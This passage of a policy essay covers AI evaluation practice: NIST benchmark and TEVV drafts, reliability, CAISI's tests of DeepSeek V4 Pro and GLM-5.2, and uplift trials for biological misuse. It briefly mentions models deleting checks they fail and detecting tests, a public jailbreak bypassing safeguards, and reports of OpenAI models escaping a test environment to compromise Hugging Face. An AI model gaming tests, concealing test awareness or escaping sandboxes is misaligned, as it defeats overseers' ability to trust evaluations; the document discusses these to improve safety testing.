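The method also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for AI models, or that the labels are wrong even for people. Either explanation is a problem for a developer that wants to set a limit such as "can answer expert-level questions", because those questions may be no harder for the models than the ones labelled undergraduate.

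NIST lets evaluators choose which kind of accuracy to measure and how to calculate it, but asks them to state both choices explicitly. The report supplies much of the method that the AI RMF lacks for this type of test and makes weak evidence easier to recognize, but it doesn't set a limit or a required level of confidence.

### Whether reliability should count as well

The Princeton researchers thought the draft guide put too much weight on accuracy. They asked NIST to make reliability an evaluation objective in its own right, and pointed out that the AI RMF already treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI. They divide reliability into four parts:

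- **Consistency.** Does an agent get the same result when it repeats a task?
- **Robustness.** Does it cope with reworded instructions and technical faults?
- **Predictability.** Can it tell when it is likely to fail?
- **Safety.** How bad are its failures?

Two agents can have the same accuracy but differ greatly in consistency. Suppose each solves 80 of 100 tasks on average. The first always fails the same 20 tasks, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every task. A business can avoid giving the first agent the 20 tasks it can't do. The second agent's chance of succeeding on all five runs of the same task is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%.

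NIST's statisticians found a milder version of this in real data. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables and judging whether arguments are valid, but they were more consistent on individual questions in the table task. The mixed model can separate this inconsistency from differences between questions, so NIST already has a tool for part of what Princeton wants.

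The Princeton researchers drew their evidence from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and newer models may do better. They also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make an agent look overconfident when it was right. When they removed questions with known errors from a customer service benchmark, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

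For misuse, though, inconsistency can make a model more dangerous than its average score suggests. An attacker who can try each task five times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, would still complete only 80 tasks with the steady agent. With the erratic agent, the attacker would have a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup>) of succeeding at least once on any given task. A low consistency score is therefore a reason for a company not to rely on an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent is less useful to criminals. Both calculations need repeated runs, which supports Princeton's request to make such runs a basic requirement rather than an option.

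The researchers also suggest that reliability thresholds could inform decisions about deployment, as they do in aviation, where systems have to meet stricter targets if their failure would be more serious. They don't propose a specific threshold for AI.

### Comments from civil rights groups

Eighteen organizations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), commented on the same draft. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a test of whether several language models would steer potential buyers towards different neighbourhoods by race when recommending houses. NFHA concluded that the most important decisions come in the draft's first stage, because a well-run test can still miss discrimination if nobody set out to look for it.

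The groups asked NIST to recommend tests for two kinds of discrimination in fields such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means a model gives different answers to people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means its results are worse for one group overall. The groups also want NIST to support new benchmarks for these fields and recommend monitoring after deployment.

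Some of their advice would help with any frontier model. NFHA used automated scoring, but people who checked the raw data by hand found invented answers and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed. NFHA also found that a test can stop working when a company withdraws the AI model that marks the answers. A developer that wanted to compare results from year to year would need to plan for that.

The letter also asks NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation reveals harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. The AI RMF's Manage function leaves that response to the organization, so a developer that consulted both the AI RMF and the testing guide would still have to decide for itself which result should stop a release. CAISI could reasonably reply that such recommendations belong under Manage rather than in a guide to testing.

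### The international network's version

CAISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of AI institutes and other government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In December 2025, CAISI hosted the members in San Diego to discuss automated tests, and it later wrote that their preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts, such as the draft guide (CAISI, 2026). The network completed its first best-practice document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It builds on NIST AI 800-2 and is for evaluators who are independent of the developer.

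For elicitation, the network advises evaluators to divide the test questions into three separate sets. Evaluators look closely at two to five questions to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% to improve the prompts and settings, and keep the last 20–30% for the final score. Without this split, evaluators who try many prompts and keep the best one may end up with a prompt that happens to suit the test questions.

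This is sound advice, but it makes the statistical problem worse. On a test of 198 questions, 20–30% is about 40 to 59 questions, and the 95% margin for a score of 80% grows from 5.6 points to between 10 and 12. Keeping 600 questions for the final score would require a benchmark of 2,000 to 3,000. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark could tune the prompts on a different set of similar tasks and keep the whole benchmark for the final score.

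The network also tells evaluators to look for cheating, such as a model deleting the checks it is failing, and for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. Evaluators should report any output that states this, but they can't treat the absence of such output as proof that the model hasn't detected the test. The glossary recommends preregistration, in which evaluators plan their experiments and have a draft of the report approved before they start work with the model. This would make it harder to change the analysis after a bad result.

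The document's scope excludes much of what frontier developers need, including tests of safeguards, studies of how models tend to behave, trials with human participants, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other publications. Because it doesn't cover interpretation, an evaluator could follow every instruction without learning whether the resulting score was acceptable.

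UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a French institute in the network recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. This advice would suit well-funded developers too. A test that couldn't change anyone's decision might still be good research, but it wouldn't do what Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF requires.

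### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, in April 2026, less than three months after releasing its draft guide. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. The published evaluation shows roughly how far CAISI followed its own advice.

CAISI chose its benchmarks well. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to them before it saw the results. Two were held-out tests, so DeepSeek's model was unlikely to have trained on the answers. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report put the model level with American models about two months old, so the choice of tests moved the estimate of its lag by about six months. However, CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks added little, because all four models it compared scored between 90% and 100% on them.

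CAISI was less clear about the purpose. It described what it measured, but it didn't say what decision the comparison was for.

CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check for errors. CAISI gave the models the same software and controlled how much text they could process. This setup suits a comparison, but it may understate what a determined attacker could do. The budget for hacking tasks was one million tokens, by a weighted count. In the British study of token budgets, models were still improving at 50 million, although the two counts aren't directly comparable. CAISI also estimated the model's hacking score of 32% from a subset of the tasks, and said so in a note.

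CAISI based the overall comparison on a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method's formula has the same form as the mixed model above, with an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than 12 times as high.

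The overall score doesn't show how a model's performance varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but solved 32% of the hacking challenges, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. A developer that set a limit on a model's hacking ability couldn't tell from the overall score whether the model exceeded it. By July, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it was reporting a separate combined score for hacking.

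The May evaluation gives 95% intervals for the combined scores but not for individual benchmarks, although the draft calls for a measure of uncertainty. On GPQA-Diamond, it lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% and Opus 4.6 at 91%. With 198 questions, the 95% margin on each score is about 4 points, so the difference is too small to rank the models. CAISI added the missing uncertainties in the July assessment, which gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's score as 90.4 ± 2.1. The 2.1 matches one standard error under the simple formula, so a reader has to roughly double it to get a 95% margin.

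One entry in that assessment shows why it matters how a margin of error is calculated, as well as whether one is reported. GPT-5.5 scored "100.0 ± 0.0" on a mathematics benchmark of 30 problems. That fairly describes its results on those problems, but the margin is far too narrow for an estimate of how it would do on similar ones. A model that could solve only 90.5% of similar problems would still get all 30 right about one time in 20.

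CAISI qualified several of its claims about DeepSeek V4 Pro. For instance, it warned that the scores it measures on one software benchmark tend to be lower than those other evaluators report. But it gave no uncertainty interval for its headline figure of eight months, and it published no transcripts or results for individual questions with the evaluation. Publishing the questions would spoil the held-out tests, so there is good reason to keep some of this material private. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators be open about their purpose and methods while withholding such details.

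The GLM-5.2 assessment tested safeguards as well as capability. CAISI sent the model 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, even when evaluators used a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass safeguards. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI concluded that the safeguards didn't fully prevent help with hacking, and added that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. CAISI did not specify what refusal rate would be acceptable.

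Z.ai had already published the weights by then, so no result could have kept them private. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI, was better timed. It came out when the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3 but was still planning to publish its weights. A worrying result could in principle have changed that plan, but the decision was Moonshot's.

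## NIST's proposed standard for testing and evaluation

NIST can publish and revise its benchmark guidance on its own. A technical standard takes longer because experts from companies, governments, universities and other groups negotiate the text in a standards body until they reach consensus. A standard is voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires it, but such requirements make many standards hard to avoid. For example, a hospital buying software can name a standard in the contract instead of writing its own requirements.

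NIST reports two recurring complaints about AI standards, that they come too slowly and that too few kinds of experts help write them. Solving one problem tends to worsen the other, because more participants means more negotiation. In March 2025, NIST started a pilot project to address both with "zero drafts", thorough early texts that a standards body can start from. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects public comments, then writes and revises a full draft before giving it to a standards body. It offered four topics and chose two, TEVV and the public documentation of AI models and datasets.

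NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a text that NIST would submit to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States on the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations. If both committees took it up, NIST would have no more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor. The committees could therefore remove anything NIST had included, or add a safety limit it had left out.

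### The 2025 outline

NIST proposes a high-level standard that would apply to every sector and every type of AI system. It doesn't plan to prescribe test methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. An appendix would list common methods with their strengths and weaknesses, and another would give worked examples.

Much of the outline concerns vocabulary, because people in AI use words such as "red teaming" inconsistently and NIST wants definitions that also make sense in fields such as medicine and nuclear energy. The table applies the outline's four main terms to the earlier example of a developer that sets a limit of 40 solved hacking tasks out of 100.

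| Term | Meaning in the outline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, by a documented method | All the work of judging the model's hacking ability, including interviews with experts |
| Testing | One method of evaluation, which measures defined characteristics by a strict, repeatable procedure | Running the 100 tasks with ten attempts at each |
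| Verification | Evaluation against a specification | Checking that the model solves fewer than 40 tasks |
| Validation | Evaluation against the needs of a particular use | A power company checking that the model finds flaws in its own network |

Validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, so a frontier developer can't validate a general-purpose model for all its uses. The developer can verify the model without knowing who the users will be, for example by specifying that it must not solve more than 40 tasks and then checking that it doesn't. But the developer still has to know something about attackers to choose a sensible specification.

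NIST's guidance for evaluators would cover roughly these steps:

1. Set objectives with input from interested parties. Preventing misuse is one of NIST's examples.
2. Turn the objectives into requirements that someone can assess, and identify those that nobody can.
3. Choose methods that suit the requirements, the budget and the evaluators' skills.
4. Carry out the evaluation with assessors who have enough resources, support and independence.
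5. Report what the evaluators could and couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they made their choices.
6. Respond to the findings, and repeat the evaluation when the results may have gone out of date.

Mistakes in the second step can undermine every later step. NIST's example is an organization that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model. Its results could be accurate but not reveal a weakness in the servers that would let a thief copy the model.

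The outline sets no pass marks. An organization defines its own requirements, and TEVV assesses how far the system meets them. NIST writes that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is generally not achievable for large models, and that evaluators will often have only probabilistic findings. NIST doesn't set a required level of confidence for those findings, so the organization must also decide what level is sufficient.

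The reporting step could make a weak test easier to spot, especially if the final standard listed what to report. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) has such a list, based on the design of many existing evaluations. It includes the exact version of the model, the tools it could use and its limit on tokens or queries. A standard could require developers to disclose all of these without dictating what they should be.

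### Progress since the outline

NIST took comments on the TEVV outline until September 12, 2025. In the 2026 slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads the project at NIST, wrote that his group was still drafting text from the outlines and was excited to see whether the process could speed up standards. The project's web page, updated on July 30, 2026, still listed only an outline for TEVV. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a full draft or of a handover to INCITS/AI.

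The other zero draft started later but has moved faster. NIST took comments on *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) until October 17, 2025, and released a full draft in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), it was the first document the project had produced in full, and it contains practical templates. Agreeing on the fields in a form is probably easier than agreeing on what makes an evaluation valid.

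NIST has meanwhile published another draft on the same subject, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment from August 7 to October 6. It describes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment. As in a decathlon, the system goes through a set of events, and each produces data on something the organization wants to measure. NIST doesn't present this draft as part of the zero-drafts project, but the two overlap considerably. NIST's first question to commenters was about the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which the zero-drafts outline was supposed to settle a year earlier.

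### An appendix for frontier models

The Frontier Model Forum asked for a separate appendix in its comments on this outline. The Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. AI companies belong to it and support it, so it speaks for companies that the appendix would cover.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) agrees with NIST about the limits of formal verification but thinks the outline misses a more basic difficulty. It compares a frontier model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. That program is also probabilistic and can't be formally verified, but its inputs and outputs are narrow and people understand what could go wrong. A frontier model's developer can't easily list the model's abilities and risks in advance, so deciding what to test is much harder.

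The second reason is that abilities in biology and hacking could lead to damage that is fast, large and irreversible. The Forum says this risk has led companies to write safety frameworks that call for different testing from ordinary AI, for instance with much more detailed threat models. It suggests that the appendix cover these practices, which include comparing a model's abilities with those of others, testing it on a bottleneck in an attack, and simulating the threat.

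It also made several requests for the standard as a whole:

- Define models and systems separately, because a system usually adds safeguards to the model, and some risks appear only in the finished product.
- Distinguish testing during development from conformity assessment, in which someone checks whether a product meets a standard.
- Explain how to measure marginal risk.
- Set out how to find and involve experts, such as virologists with laboratory experience.

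One argument for a single standard for all AI is that developers and their customers have to exchange test results, because each knows things the other doesn't. This is easier if "validated" means the same thing to a frontier developer and a hospital. A separate standard would also need a boundary between "advanced" general-purpose AI and other AI, and someone would have to keep updating it.

Other industry groups liked the general approach. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives whose members include leading AI developers, welcomed an "overarching framework" in place of prescriptive methods. The US Chamber of Commerce also backed voluntary standards (Richards, 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*). Their support for flexibility is unsurprising, since both groups have members who would have to pay for any tests a standard required.

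The Forum's proposal keeps most of the advantages of a single standard, since its appendix would extend the common text and not replace it. The arguments about X-rays and irreversible harm are also sound. The content of the appendix is more worrying. The Forum wants NIST to draw on the Forum's own technical reports, one of which, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes emerging industry practice and calls the result a snapshot. A standard that copied this practice would be realistic, but companies could meet it without changing what they do. The Forum's comments also don't propose a pass mark.

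The Forum didn't specify whether it wanted the appendix to be normative or informative. In ISO and IEC standards, a normative annex contains requirements, while an informative one only offers help. A company could ignore an informative annex on frontier models and still claim to meet the standard.

### Tests on data that models haven't seen

NIST started running tests itself while the TEVV standard was still an outline. It launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) on July 27, 2026, and opened the evaluation period in August. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the voluntary programme.

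In AITE, data providers each contribute an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit AI models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and scores them all with the same metrics. Keeping the data hidden guards against contamination. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard with each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty. Developers can stay out of the programme, but those that submit a model can't count on keeping a poor result private.

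NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which require the model to interpret images:

- **Quantum dots.** The model helps with an early step in controlling tiny semiconductor devices that can trap single electrons. There are 641 trials.
- **Human genomes.** The model examines images of genetic variants, as part of the work of building reliable reference data. There are 10,000 trials.
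- **Public safety.** The model identifies emergencies in images. There are 3,000 trials.

The genome test's size allows a more precise estimate of a model's error rate. If a model made errors in 20% of 10,000 independent trials, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 on a benchmark of 198 questions. But a narrow margin on genome images doesn't show how well a model would perform in emergencies, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* that people shouldn't expect similar performance on new data and tasks, because the programme has so few tests so far.

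None of AITE's first three tests covers hacking, weapons or a model's safeguards. They ask only for text answers, so they also can't show what an AI agent might do with access to other computers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the launch followed reports of such a case. According to the reports, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

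The programme may grow into some of these areas. It launched with results from a single model, but NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough security to handle sensitive but unclassified government data. Hidden data would suit tests of dangerous capabilities especially well, since publishing the questions could help attackers as well as developers who want a better score. A public leaderboard would suit them less well, because it would show criminals which model to use. NIST would also need to set a threshold if it wanted to base decisions on the scores. It currently says that its results are not an endorsement of any product.

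### Whether standards can keep pace

On October 12, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute said that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. It added in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice first, which could inform formal standards later.

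The order makes sense given how long formal standards take. An ISO standard typically needs about three years from proposal to publication, so a TEVV draft that NIST handed over in December 2026 might not become a standard until the end of 2029. Best-practice guides can take much less time. The international network of AI institutes finished its guide to benchmark tests less than six months after CAISI's draft came out. But the network was quick partly because only ten members had to agree, and NIST started the zero drafts to involve more people.

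Some parts of a standard also go out of date faster than others. A list of hacking tasks may be too easy within a year. A rule that requires testing only before release would already be out of date, if the institute is right about risks during development. But some rules don't depend on how capable models are, such as requiring developers to write down their limit before testing, report the number of attempts, and keep the whole confidence interval below the limit. The speed of AI progress is therefore a good reason for NIST to leave specific tests out of the standard, but not to leave out rules for making decisions.

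Disagreement among experts may be the greater obstacle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of problems: those where experts lack a technical consensus, those where experts agree but organizations fail to act, and conflicts with established risk management. A consensus standard can help most with the second kind, for example in reporting how a test was run. It can't provide a reliable way to convert a hacking score into a probability of harm, because that takes research.

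Faster standards would also leave open who can enforce them. The AI Security Institute says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements, and it has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's approach. The first is the definition of harms and acceptable risks, and the others include powers to get access to models and a power to stop.

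Developers have made their own proposals. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and for national and international standards that complement each other. The same month, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That private body, supervised by a federal agency, writes rules for US brokers and can fine or expel those who break them. An AI body with similar powers could change its tests without waiting for an international committee, and could act on the results. Without such powers or supervision, its members could ignore results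 they didn't like.

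## Measuring how much a model helps people do harm

NIST's hidden-data programme, like the benchmark tests before it, scores what a model does by itself. To assess misuse risk, a developer also needs to know what a person could do with the model's help. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But an attacker using the model still has to ask a useful question, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the physical work, and a beginner may fail at all three.

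An uplift study measures the person and the model together. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the model, set both the same task and compare the results:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 10% of people succeed with the model and 5% succeed without it, the uplift is 5 percentage points. Researchers often report the risk ratio instead, which is the first rate divided by the second, or 2 in this case. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both have a risk ratio of 5, but the uplift is 4 points in the first case and 40 in the second.

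Random assignment also matters, because people who choose to use a model may be keener or more skilled than people who don't. The group without the model provides the baseline for measuring marginal risk, which is central to NIST's misuse guidance.

On November 24, 2026, CAISSI released an initial public draft on uplift studies, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. ("SI" here means any AI.) NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until February 22, 2027, so the final version will not appear before then. Researchers who run or review uplift studies have already published their own advice on most of the choices these studies involve.

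### Participants, comparison groups and tasks

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from four kinds of validity that social scientists use to judge experiments. Three of them (construct, internal and external validity) also appear in NIST's Playbook. The fourth, statistical conclusion validity, is whether the data support the claimed link between a treatment and an outcome. The paper adds a principle on transparency, repeatability and verification.

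A trial's external validity depends heavily on how closely its participants resemble the people in the threat profile. A trial with undergraduates is weak evidence of how much a model would help a team of trained virologists. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

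The comparison group should have whatever an attacker would have without the model, usually the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists several ways this comparison can go wrong. Search engines now include AI answers, so people in the comparison group may get AI help without looking for it. They may also use a chatbot at home, or hear the model's advice from someone in the other group. All of these shrink the measured uplift by making the two groups more alike, so a carelessly run study will tend to make a model look safer than it is.

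The tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for the real attack, and the choice of task can greatly change the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which novices did biology tasks at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the models' own benchmark scores would have overstated what these people could do. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

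There is also disagreement about what to do with the results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour, and that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". One of its reasons is that nobody currently uses these studies for a go/no-go decision. That may be true of much research, but a developer deciding whether to release a model does face such a decision. The developer needs a number with a known uncertainty for the comparison in Measure 2.6, and the description to understand why the number came out as it did.

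### How many people a study needs

A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)² × [p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) + p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²

- p<sub>0</sub> is the success rate without the model, and p<sub>1</sub> is the rate with it.
- z<sub>1</sub> is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, which limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none.
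- z<sub>2</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

For a rise from 5% to 10%, the study needs about 430 people in each group. The square of 1.96 + 0.84 is about 7.85. The bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, which divided by 0.05² gives 55, and 7.85 × 55 is about 430. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, though the formula is less exact when very few people succeed.

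| Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 10 points | about 140 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points | about 80 |

The small increases at the top of the table take the most participants to detect, and they might matter if the harm is catastrophic. Researchers can use fewer participants if they choose an easier task, but that task will be less like the real threat.

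A study that finds no significant uplift also hasn't shown that the uplift is small. Suppose a developer holds a model back only if a study finds significant uplift. The fewer people it recruits, the more likely the model is to pass. Suppose instead that the model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for uplift is below a limit of 5 percentage points. If the model truly gives no help and 5% of people succeed in both groups, the developer needs about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. Recruiting too few people would then make the model less likely to pass, which seems the right incentive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* more modestly asks that reports state what a study does and doesn't have the power to show.

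### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

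All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then used random numbers from a public NIST service to assign 77 people to a group with the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off, so the trial tested the models' capabilities more than their safeguards.

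Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues took many of the precautions that *STREAM (ChemBio)* would suggest. They blocked AI tools for the internet group, including AI answers in search results, and the two groups worked in separate spaces. Four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools anyway, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had one representative on its advisory board. It had no authority over the design.

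Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. As a difference, that interval is roughly −10 to +7 points. A developer could have concluded that uplift from these models was below 10 points for people and tasks like these, but not that it was below 5.

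The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the study 90% power. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, it had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% to detect a tripling.

The other results mostly suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The model group also got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

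A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been with a larger sample, because the researchers chose the analysis after the fact. But it suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have a very large effect on this kind of task.

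It is hard to know whether the trial made the models look better or worse than they would be in real use. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. But the participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model spot what had gone wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

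### What the transcripts showed

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND published an analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their analysis makes it less convincing that the result is fully explained by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. If tacit knowledge were the full explanation, better models might not change the result much.

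Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at the choice of DNA pieces for the assembly task, which people could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, so hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

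But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The models had often given wrong advice, and roughly half of the group had lost their chance before hands-on skill could matter.

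The researchers point out that some of the other 31 might have failed at the lab work anyway. People who chose correctly may also have been more capable in general, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for the rest. If the 41% rate applied to all 60, about 25 people would have succeeded at this task instead of 12.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much worse. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This seems likely, although they examined the quality of the advice and didn't test the new models with a new group of novices. Better advice would remove one obstacle in one of the three core tasks, so the effect on the main outcome could still be small. Their work supports the argument for rich description, because the success rates alone would not have shown that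 so many people had failed at the computer.

### Results that arrive too late

Participants in the Active Site study finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026. A developer that relied on the paper today would be using evidence about models that its current ones replaced long ago.

METR notes, in an account by one of the trial's co-authors, that companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing training a model and its planned release. A trial like this takes much longer. A team of four worked on this one for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. The researchers gave the model group access to new releases from the three companies as they appeared, including GPT-5. This kept the trial more current, but it means the result doesn't describe any particular model.

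The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the costs METR gives for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger barrier than cost. It proposes running a trial of several models about every six months and using benchmarks to assess models released in between. The trials would show how well the benchmarks predict what people can do.

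METR limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds worrying uplift from a model on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't do that for a frontier model with open weights, so the trial would have to happen before release. The proposal also works only if the relation between benchmark scores and uplift stays fairly stable between trials. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because a model could start getting one crucial decision right, such as the choice of DNA pieces, without much change in its average score.

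A quicker design compares a new model with an older one. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of working time to make a program that fine-tunes an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study tested AI research rather than misuse, but the same design could quickly show whether a new model helps novices more than the last one did.

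The weakness is that the comparison group also has AI. If the older model already gave dangerous help, a small improvement over it would be falsely reassuring. Adding a third group with only the internet would solve this but require more participants.

Shared materials could also save time. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and list standard task libraries among the emerging solutions. If successive trials used the same tasks, researchers could compare results from year to year and wouldn't have to design each study from scratch.

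Until trials get faster, a developer should give more weight to old results that found dangerous uplift than to those that found little. A trial that found dangerous uplift in 2025 would still be a reason for concern, because newer models are unlikely to be less helpful unless their safeguards are better. A finding of little uplift becomes weaker evidence with every new release.

### How much uplift is too much

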